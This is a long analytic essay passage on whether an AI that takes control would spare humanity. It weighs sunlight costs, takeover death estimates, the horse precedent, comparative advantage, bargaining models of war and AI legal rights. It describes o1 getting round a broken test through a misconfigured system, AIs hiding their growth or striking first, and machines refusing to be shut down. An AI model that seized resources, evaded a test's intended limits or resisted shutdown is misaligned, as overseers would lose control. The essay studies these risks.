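The model also assumes one agent maximizing one utility function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that no real intelligence works this way. Evolution gave animals many separate drives, such as hunger, fear and disgust, that hold one another in check. Heylighen says language models absorb a similar mixture of values from human writing and choose each step of a plan because it seems plausible in context. He argues that a language model asked to design a better paperclip factory would never propose using human flesh, even if that were possible.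 An agent that judged everything by its effect on a single goal, he says, would have to search through more possibilities than all the particles in the universe could compute.

The argument about computation shows that no agent can find the perfect plan, but a good one may be enough. Chess programs can't examine every possible game, yet they beat every human player. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a related point, that someone who can't predict such a program's next move can still predict that it will win. Heylighen would answer that chess, unlike an economy, is a closed world with fixed rules. But collecting sunlight is one of the simpler things an advanced industry could do, and physicists have already sketched how.

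His evidence about language models is better, though it describes systems trained mainly to imitate and please people. Yudkowsky expects training on hard problems to change that. He cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a piece of software that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the software with an instruction to print the answer. OpenAI had trained o1 by rewarding chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, which Yudkowsky thinks teaches persistence. The model got past an obstacle in a way its testers hadn't planned, but each step was one a computer expert might plausibly take, and the episode doesn't show that the model was maximizing anything.

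The more values an AI has, the more likely it is that one of them concerns people. But Yudkowsky argues that if training leaves an AI with a hundred different wants, at least one can probably always use a little more energy, and that this is reason enough for the AI to collect all the sunlight.

### Goals that can be satisfied

An agent with limited wants might be satisfied long before it needed the Earth's sunlight. How easily an agent is satisfied also affects which kind of power it prefers, as Tarsney shows with an example in his proof that no convergent goal can rank every option. With ten possible outcomes, an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers to rule that one out, because this guarantees success, while the other option succeeds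 11 times in 12. An agent that values only one outcome prefers to make that outcome more likely, because this gives it a one in four chance of success instead of one in nine.

An AI that is easy to please would therefore have little use for the Earth's sunlight. It might still disarm people if the one outcome it wanted to prevent was being switched off. Tarsney also leaves open how far one agent's power comes at another's expense. In his example, friends order a pizza together, and each is so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings, so they all have complete power over the outcome at once. If people and an AI wanted different things, they would not all have complete power.

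In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon suggested that an agent could "satisfice", or accept any plan that is good enough. In the Bit Universe, an agent satisfied with a score of 1 could leave the people alone, but it could equally well burn their region and score 2, since both plans are good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also object that one sure way to meet a target is to build a second, powerful agent that pursues it without limit. Yudkowsky compares this to a lazy person who owns hard-working genies and may find it least tiring to let them do everything.

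He thinks commercial pressure also works against modest AIs. If OpenAI built one that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. He adds that some AIs being modest wouldn't stop others from being ambitious, just as many people stop working once they have a million dollars but Elon Musk did not.

These are good objections to relying on a target alone. Limited goals could still help if the designer also had the agent choose, among the plans that meet the target, the one that changes the world least. Limited goals also shrink the gain from taking people's resources. Suppose Bostrom's AI, whose goal is to make only 32 paperclips, is already certain of success to within one part in a trillion. Taking over the Earth to check its count again could add at most a trillionth to its expected utility, so it wouldn't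 do so if it valued sparing people at slightly more than that. In a civilization of many AIs, though, one without such limits could collect the light that the others left, unless they prevented it.

### The price of leaving the light

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius R of 6,400 kilometres at a distance d of 150 million kilometres. Sunlight spreads evenly over a sphere of that radius, so the Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

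πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about as much as the Sun gives off in 14 milliseconds out of each year.

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that superintelligent machines would never bother to take the Earth's sunlight, because it is such a small share of the Sun's output. In 2024 Yudkowsky compared that share, about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, to $77 of the roughly $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods company LVMH. Arnault wouldn't miss $77, but he won't send it to you unless he wants to. Even if he gave $77 to one random cause after another, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that. Similarly, an AI that left a gap in its collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth would have slightly less energy for everything it cared about, and would get nothing in return unless it cared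 about something on the Earth. Yudkowsky offered the comparison only to answer the argument from the size of the Solar System, not to prove that an AI would have no concern for people.

Sparing the Earth's sunlight could mean giving up more than the equivalent of $77. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, and light reaches the Earth from every part of its disc. Collectors orbiting at Mercury's distance would therefore have to leave a gap about 860,000 kilometres wide to keep the whole Sun visible from the Earth. The light passing through that gap would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output, equivalent to $2.3 million of Arnault's fortune, and most of it would miss the Earth. A second set of collectors near the Earth could catch nearly all of the surplus, bringing the loss back towards the equivalent of $77.

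Suppose the agent's utility outside the Earth is proportional to the light it collects, and let V be its utility from collecting all of it. Taking the Earth's share gains it 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ V. By Theorem 3, the agent spares that light only if it values a sunlit Earth above a dark one by more than this gain. An agent willing to give up a billionth of V to save the Earth would therefore leave it its sunlight, but one willing to give up only a ten-billionth would not.

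To spare people, an AI would have to keep the Earth livable as well as leave it sunlight. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, thinks the damage from rapid industrial growth on the Earth is a more important danger than a Dyson swarm. He guesses that keeping the planet livable would slow an AI by about a month. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, makes a similar estimate, and says preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources that AIs could ever reach. He adds that AIs could keep people alive with even fewer resources, for example by moving them into a shelter or by scanning their brains and running them as software.

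| What the AI would give up | Cost |
|---|---|
| Light through a gap at Mercury's distance, with the surplus lost | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output |
| Light that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| A month of expansion, at a billionth a year | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything it could reach |
| Resources to run people as software (Redwood Research) | about 10⁻¹² of everything it could reach |
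| Energy in the food that everyone eats | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output |

Growing food takes far more energy than the food contains, so the figure in the last row is a minimum. An AI that cared very slightly about people might choose one of the options that use fewer resources and still take the Earth. Greenblatt notes that it could boil the oceans while keeping people alive in a shelter.

### The case that an AI would care slightly

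Christiano argues that sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that even a tiny preference for or against them would matter more than what the AI could gain from people's resources. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and humanity spends more than that on things that do it no good, such as protecting nature, honouring gods that most people don't believe in, and even treating fictional characters well. Preferences that emerge from a messy process tend to be messy, and people created the AI, dealt with it and filled its training data, so it would be surprising if no trace of concern for them survived. Christiano says he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI won't care about people at all.

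Carl Shulman, who has written about advanced AI for many years, largely agrees. He also answers a separate argument by Soares, that an AI might kill people who have built one superintelligence because they could build a rival. Shulman replies that guarding people would take little energy. If each person had ten AI guards using 100 watts apiece, all the guards together would need 8 TW, or about two parts in 10¹⁴ of the Sun's output.

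Other replies dispute the comparison with Arnault. He has given tens of millions of dollars to charity. One reader of Yudkowsky's argument also objected that people would not be asking for a gift, since they already have the sunlight. Suppose you had founded a small company that earned you $77 a year. Arnault takes it over by force and builds it into a business earning $170 billion, and you ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. The real Arnault would probably agree. The same reader accepted that this doesn't show what an AI would do. Arnault would agree because he is human and knows what hunger and fairness are, and whether the AI would know these things is in doubt.

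National parks are a real case of the powerful leaving something alone. The Earth makes up 0.2% of the mass of the planets, and countries protect a larger share of their land than that. Parks often occupy land with little economic value, which some people raise as an objection to the comparison, but several American parks lie close to large cities, and parks produce little partly because the law forbids building in them. The comparison is less comforting from the animals' side. Governments keep parks because people enjoy or value them, rangers decide how many deer or elephants may live there, and most of the land outside has gone to farms and towns.

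Turchin replies that even an AI that doesn't care about people could have a reason to spare them. An AI can't be sure that it is alone in the universe, and it might need millions of years to find out. If it met another civilization, that civilization would want to know whether the AI could be trusted, and might look at how it had treated its makers. Sparing people would be evidence of good faith and would take few resources. Turchin compares it to paying a dollar a year to store an inherited work of art that someone may one day want to buy.

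The signal is worth sending if p × v is greater than the value of the Earth's light to the AI, where p is the chance that the outcome of such a meeting depends on the signal and v is the share of its resources the AI would gain. If p is one in a million and v is one in a thousand, the product is 10⁻⁹, about twice the value of the Earth's light. Nobody has a sound basis for either number, and if p were one in ten million, the signal would no longer be worth sending. One critic objected that other AIs might see nothing wrong in exploiting beings too weak to retaliate. Another answered that any civilization that feared being the weaker one would take notice.

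### Why slight concern might not help

The pseudonymous essayist gwern thinks these replies single out humanity without good reason. By the time an AI could surround the Sun, it might have many predecessors, most of them AIs. Gwern imagines people pleading with a system called GPT-100, which answers that if it gave them an Earth, every GPT-99 would want one too. The objection is serious for an AI that divides a small charitable budget equally among all claimants. It is weaker if the AI gives any weight to history, because only humans began the process.

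Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, argues that if an AI might pick up a trillionth part of concern for weak beings from its human training data, it might pick up just as much of other human preferences, such as enjoying the suffering of enemies or holding arbitrary power over others. Dai says he might rather die than live under the resulting mixture. Christiano replies that he was disputing only the claim that an AI would care so little about people either way that it would use them for their atoms. He thinks it quite possible that an AI would care about people in ways they would hate.

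Soares doubts that slight concern for people would survive in a form they would recognize. An AI that cared a little about something roughly like humans could satisfy itself by building an improved imitation of them. He compares this to people who decide to preserve nature but also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and who might change nature a great deal to do it. The Bit Universe gives a small example of such a change, in which the agent with a weight of 2 turned the people's 10 into 11. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values in full.

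His claim that slight concern is nearly as hard to achieve as full alignment is less convincing, because far more sets of values would lead an AI to leave people alive than would lead it to build the future that people want. But he is right that the concern has to be for the right thing as well as strong enough. Estimates of how much an AI would give up by sparing people don't address what it would care about.

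### Estimates of how many would die

In his notes, Greenblatt estimates that if AIs acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die as a result. He puts the chance that everyone would die at 25%.

Competition for resources accounts for more than half of this. He expects industrial growth alone to kill about 30% of people, and gives it a 15% chance of killing everyone. Most of the rest comes from the struggle for power, in which an AI might kill people to win or to secure its position. A small part comes from AIs that want people dead or changed beyond recognition.

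He thinks it 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people, either because they cared or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that such a motive would fail to save people from industrial growth. The AIs might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed a serious loss. They might be racing one another, so that any that slowed down to protect people would lose a large share of the resources. Or they might never act on the motive. He observes that human organizations are very bad at tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70% (0.85 × 0.8).

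The result depends heavily on the first number, the chance that AIs would care even a little. One reader of the notes put that chance at no more than 15%, which would lower the result from 70% to at most 12%. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks a takeover would kill either relatively few people or everyone, and puts expected deaths at about 89% of humanity. One of his reasons is that people would fight back. The 2016 model leaves out resistance. Including it would make the Earth harder to take, but would also give the AI a motive for killing people that would remain however much spare sunlight it had.

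## Horses, trade and bargaining: does competition for resources lead to conflict?

In the early twentieth century, American working horses and mules ate the crops from more than a quarter of the country's harvested land. By 1960 people had put nearly all of that land to other uses, and the horses had not resisted. A group can therefore lose the resources it lives on without conflict. But people can trade, vote and fight, so the horse case is only a partial guide to what might happen to them.

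### The working horse in the United States

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) shows that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. A mature farm horse needed about three acres of crops a year. In 1915, feeding all the country's working animals took 93 million acres of cropland, an area about the size of Japan, and those on farms also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture. By 1960, horses and mules needed only 5 million acres of crops. Farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people, with many turning to soybeans, and used most of the pasture for dairy cows and beef cattle.

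Tractors ran on fuel instead of oats. Once people no longer needed horses for farm work, they took over the land that had grown the horses' feed. The power available on farms also rose more than fourfold between 1910 and 1960, while the area harvested hardly changed.

Tractors took decades to replace working animals on farms. In 1940 tractors supplied about 65% of the power on farms, but four-fifths of the farms with tractors still kept working animals. In 1956 about two-thirds of the farms that used horses or mules worked them for fewer than ten days in the year (Csorba, 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*).

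Slaughterhouses turned some of the horses into food for dogs and cats. From 1948 to 1958, the number slaughtered for animal food equaled about 40% of the decline in the number of horses on farms, up from 6% in 1940. Mares were still having foals, so more horses died than the population fell by, and the share of dead horses that became pet food was smaller. Much of the decline probably came from farmers not replacing horses that grew old.

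The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924. *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who says there was always a wage at which all of them could have kept working, but that it was too low to pay for their feed.

Some horses survived for another reason. By 1999 the United States had 5.3 million again, and people kept almost all of them for recreation.

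### How people differ from horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that machines would replace human labour as they had replaced horses. The number of horses in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways took over from stagecoaches, because people still needed horses for short journeys and farm work. The internal combustion engine then took over those jobs too.

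In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that Leontief missed several differences between horses and people. People own capital, so they can receive income from the machines that replace them. They can also vote to tax that income or restrict the machines, and they can revolt. Horses could not bargain over their feed, and their owners decided how many of them to keep.

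Ownership protects only people who own something. In 2014 the richest 1% of people held 48% of the world's wealth, while the poorer half of a population typically owns about 5% or less. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest spreading the income from robots more widely, as Alaska does with income from its oil. A state fund there paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014.

They also expect people to keep wanting other people to provide some services, such as teaching, coaching and hospitality. That would keep some people in work, but only if their customers had money to pay them. For example, if a waiter's customers live on dividends from robot factories, the waiter's job is secure only as long as those dividends continue.

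These protections also depend on human institutions that still work. Shares have value if a court will enforce ownership, and votes matter if the government can stop the machines, as Texas could by refusing to connect data centres to the grid. If those institutions failed, people would have to rely on trade or force.

### What comparative advantage promises

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose that in an hour a robot can build 12 pumps or pick 6 baskets of fruit, while a person can build 1 pump or pick 2 baskets. The robot is better at both jobs, but it gives up 2 pumps for every basket it picks, whereas the person gives up only half a pump.

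Both gain if they trade one pump for one basket. The person spends an hour picking 2 baskets and exchanges them for 2 pumps, twice as many as she could have built in that hour. The robot spends 10 minutes building those pumps and gets fruit that would have taken it 20 minutes to pick.

The result would still hold if the robot were a thousand times faster at both jobs, but trading would then save it only 0.6 seconds. If arranging the exchange took longer than that, the robot would pick its own fruit.

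The person's earnings are also limited. The robot will never give more than 2 pumps for a basket, because it could pick the basket itself in the time it takes to make 2 pumps. An hour of the person's work therefore earns her at most 4 pumps, which the robot can make in 20 minutes. The principle doesn't guarantee that this will buy the food, land and energy she needs to live.

### When wages don't cover food and energy

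Suppose a machine can do a person's daily work for $20 in repairs and wear plus 3 kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly what a one-kilowatt robot would use if it worked three times as fast. With energy at P dollars per kilowatt-hour, the most anyone will pay the person for a day's work is 20 + 3P. If feeding, housing and warming her takes 50 kilowatt-hours a day, a little less than the average person's energy use now, her living costs are 50P. She can support herself only if

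20 + 3P ≥ 50P,

which means that P must be no higher than about 43 cents.

A person who owns land can also collect rent. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. A solar farm on that area, at today's 10 watts per square metre, would produce 480 kilowatt-hours a day. The table assumes that the owner receives half of this energy as rent and that both people work for the highest wage they can get.

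| Price of energy (per kWh) | Highest daily wage | Daily cost of living | Left over without land | Left over with land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $20.30 | $5 | $15.30 | $39.30 |
| $0.40 | $21.20 | $20 | $1.20 | $97.20 |
| $1.00 | $23.00 | $50 | −$27.00 | $213.00 |

As machines bid up the price of energy, the owner becomes rich and the worker can no longer afford to live, even though neither has done anything differently and no one has attacked them. Cheaper machines have the same effect as more expensive energy. If repairs and wear cost $2 a day instead of $20, the worker would be unable to afford to live at any energy price above about 4 cents.

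The table probably makes the landless worker's position look better than it would be. If solar companies competed for farmland, the price of food would have to cover the value of the electricity the same field could produce. The 2,000 square metres that feed one person could yield 160 times as much energy as a machine needs to replace her labour. A landowner could ignore these prices and grow her own food, as long as no one took the land or taxed it at its new value.

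Energy wouldn't necessarily become expensive. New power stations would hold the price down as long as builders could keep up with demand and find sites for them. The danger comes when the number of machines grows faster than the supply of something that both they and people use.

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz reach the same conclusion in a more general model. Output depends on capital and labour, and machine labour is a perfect substitute for human labour:

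Y = F(K, H + M),

where K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Adding a unit of machine labour lowers human wages and raises the return to capital by exactly the same total, apart from what the new machine itself earns.

A simple version uses Y = √(K(H + M)), where Y is output, K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour. With 100 units each of capital and human labour and no machines, output is 100, and workers receive half of it. Adding 300 units of machine labour doubles output to 200 but halves the wage, so human workers' total income falls from 50 to 25. The machines' owners receive 75 and the owners of capital receive 100.

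If investors then raised capital to 400 units, the wage would return to its old level, so people would be no poorer, although their share of output would be much smaller. But if K stands for land, nobody can make more of it, and the wage stays low. Korinek and Stiglitz find that fixed resources eventually limit growth, human wages fall, and the owners of those resources collect the gains. Workers could lose even if production needed no land, because they would still compete for places to live.

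A tax could prevent this without slowing growth. The landowners in the example gain 50 while workers lose 25, so taxing half of the landowners' gain would raise enough to compensate the workers. The tax wouldn't reduce the supply of land, since the land exists whether or not its owner is taxed. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that replacing workers can leave everyone better off if governments can tax such gains. A government would have to be willing to impose the tax and strong enough to collect it.

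They also consider AI systems that nobody owns, which would compete with people in a Malthusian race, where both populations grow until resources run short. AI systems would turn energy, silicon and aluminium into more AI systems at a falling cost, while raising a child would still take about as much food and housing as before. At first the competition would mostly affect things people hardly need, such as silicon, but in the long run people would lose unless someone intervened. People escaped the original Malthusian trap partly by choosing to have fewer children, but that would work here only if machines limited their numbers too.

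### Does cooperation pay for any intelligent agent?

Some writers think intelligence itself would lead machines to cooperate. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report Mark Waser's argument that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals, meaning they are useful for almost any aim, so intelligent systems must become ethical. J. Storrs Hall also expects powerful AI systems to behave ethically, because they would gain from trade and comparative advantage.

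The argument works well between parties that will need each other again. A supplier that cheats a customer may lose years of later sales, and others who hear of it may refuse to deal with it. But people might stop being useful trading partners. In the 2016 model, an agent indifferent to people trades with them only while it gains more from trade than from taking their resources.

Yudkowsky makes a similar objection to relying on comparative advantage. The principle shows that people and machines can both gain if people go on existing and working, but not that people can produce more value than a superintelligence could from the same sunlight. A seller also can't charge a high price for something the buyer can get more cheaply elsewhere, however much the buyer wants it.

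His historical example is the European settlement of the Americas. Europeans could gain by trading with Native Americans, but some could gain more by taking their land. The history also gives limited support to Hall and Waser, because trade protected Native people best where their work was worth more to Europeans than their land. In much of North America, European fur traders dealt with Native hunters for generations because they needed the hunters' skill and knowledge. Settlers who wanted farmland had much less need for the people who lived on it.

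By the figures above, the land that feeds a person could yield 480 kilowatt-hours a day, while her work would save a machine 3 kilowatt-hours. A machine civilization with no concern for people would therefore need a reason other than her work to leave her the land, such as the resources it would use up in taking it.

### Why disputes don't always become wars

The political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides value. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he showed that there should normally be a peaceful settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose two sides dispute land worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 40 to each on average, so both do better with any division that gives each side more than 40.

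Let p be the machines' chance of winning a war, and let m and h be the damage it would do to machines and to people, measured as shares of the disputed resource. Machines prefer a peaceful deal to war if it gives them more than p − m, and people prefer it if the machines get less than p + h. The range of deals that both prefer is m + h wide, so it grows as war becomes more destructive.

In Fearon's model, therefore, a shared need explains why two sides disagree, but war requires a further cause. He examined three: hidden information, promises that neither side can trust, and goods that can't be divided.

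Hidden information could be a serious problem with AI. Suppose people think the machines have a 20% chance of winning the war over land worth 100, while the machines know their chance is 60%. People will concede at most 30, and the machines will accept no less than 50. The machines could try to prove their strength, but showing people a security hole would let them close it. People would have similar reasons to hide their plans to cut off the machines' power. Both sides could also gain by bluffing. Inspectors can count power stations and factories, but it is harder to measure what software could do in a war.

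The trouble with promises is worst when one side is growing stronger. Suppose the disputed resource yields 1 unit a year forever, and each year counts 5% less than the one before, so the whole stream is worth 20. Each side would lose 3 by fighting a war. People have an 80% chance of winning now, so war is worth 0.8 × 20 − 3 = 13 to them and 1 to the machines. Giving people 70% of the resource permanently would be worth 14 to them and 6 to the machines, so both should prefer it to war.

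But suppose people's chance of winning will fall to 10% by next year. They would then expect to lose more from war than they gained, and the machines could break the agreement and take everything. Even if the machines gave people this year's entire yield, waiting would be worth only 1 unit to people, compared with 13 for fighting now. People would therefore have a reason to attack even if the machines had done them no harm and sincerely offered them a good deal. Expecting this, the machines would have a reason to hide their growth or strike first.

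The chance of keeping peace depends heavily on how fast power shifts. In this example, a deal can survive only if the machines' chance of winning rises from 20% to no more than about 22% in the year. Suppose each side's chance is proportional to its industrial strength, and the machines start with a quarter of humanity's. If the machines grew by 10% while people stood still, their chance would rise to 21.6%, which is within the limit. If they doubled their strength in the year, it would rise to 33%, which is well above it. Peace would therefore be much harder to keep at the growth rates estimated for an automated economy than at ordinary industrial rates.

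Either side could make its promises easier to believe. Machines could accept slower growth, or leave people in control of something the machines couldn't quickly replace, such as the factories that make advanced chips. This second step would help only while the machines still depended on what people controlled.

Fearon thought that indivisible goods were a less convincing cause of war, because the side that gives something up can usually accept something else in return. Electricity, copper and land are easy to divide. The Earth has only one atmosphere, but the two sides could agree on a limit to its warming. Control over whether the machines stay switched on is harder to share, because either people can shut them all down or they can't. Machines that feared being shut down might not accept anything in return for that risk.

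Peace would also not guarantee people enough to live on. The largest share of a disputed resource they could get from a peaceful deal is 1 − p + m, where p is the machines' chance of winning a war and m is the share of the resource that the war would cost them. If the machines were 99% certain to win and a war would cost them 0.1% of the resource, people could get at most 1.1% of it. In an economy a hundred times the size of today's, this would be enough for everyone to live as they do now. If the machines were certain to win at no cost, people would get nothing.

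### Legal rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems with goals of their own should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They think these rights would make peace more valuable to both sides, and they propose them for people's safety rather than the AIs' welfare.

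They think people and such systems would otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Suppose living side by side is worth 3 to each side, attacking a side that holds back is worth 4, being attacked without fighting back is worth 0, and fighting each other is worth 1. Attacking then brings 4 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if it also attacks.

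Trade can change this. If it adds 2 to the value of peace for each side, both get 5 by cooperating and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Salib and Goldstein argue that just promising not to harm AIs needlessly would have little effect, but contracts would allow a long series of small exchanges. Each side could see whether the other kept its word before risking much, and would lose all future gains from trade if it attacked.

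Rights wouldn't remove the danger completely. In the same example, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by fighting back, so trade helps only if each side trusts the other enough to start trading. The gains must also remain large. If the machines' gain from trade fell from 2 to 0.1, peace would be worth 3.1 to them, and attacking would again be worth more. Hall and Waser's argument has the same weakness. Legal rights would protect people best in the early years, when machines still needed human workers, courts and factories.

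Property rights for AI systems could also make the landless worker in the earlier example lose out sooner, because a machine that can own land can legally outbid her for it. Governments could limit this by taxing land or reserving enough of it for people, but anyone adopting Salib and Goldstein's proposal would still have to weigh a lower risk of war against a higher risk of people being priced out.

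### Why an AI might limit its own power

The economist Joshua Gans gives a reason why an AI might not seek the power to take people's resources in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). He starts from a "jungle" economy, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. In such an economy, an AI that is stronger than every person and always has a use for more resources takes them all.

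Gans then asks how the AI would become so strong. He assumes that it can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI specialised in gathering power. An AI that makes paperclips would face the same problem as its human makers, because the power-gathering AI would be stronger and would want resources for its own purpose. It could take the wire, the machines and everything else, so the paperclip AI would make more paperclips if it never switched the power-gathering AI on.

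The paperclip AI would still build AIs to do research, because they would have no power to take anything from it. Gans concludes that it would have to get its resources through voluntary trade.

The argument is useful because it treats controlling AI as a problem for AIs as well as people, but its main assumption is doubtful. An AI might become more powerful by improving itself while keeping its original goal, or by running more copies of itself. Gans accepts that his conclusion fails if a single system can gain power without changing its goal, and says he can't settle whether this is possible. An AI might also find a way to give its successors the right goal even though people hadn't. The jungle model leaves out alliances and what an agent loses by using force, so it is little help in judging whether people could defend themselves together.

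Korinek and Stiglitz's model shows that people can be made worse off even if machines only trade, which Gans denies. Each trade may benefit both parties while raising prices for everyone else. If a machine company rents a field from a willing owner to build a solar farm, a family that never deals with the company may have to pay more for food.
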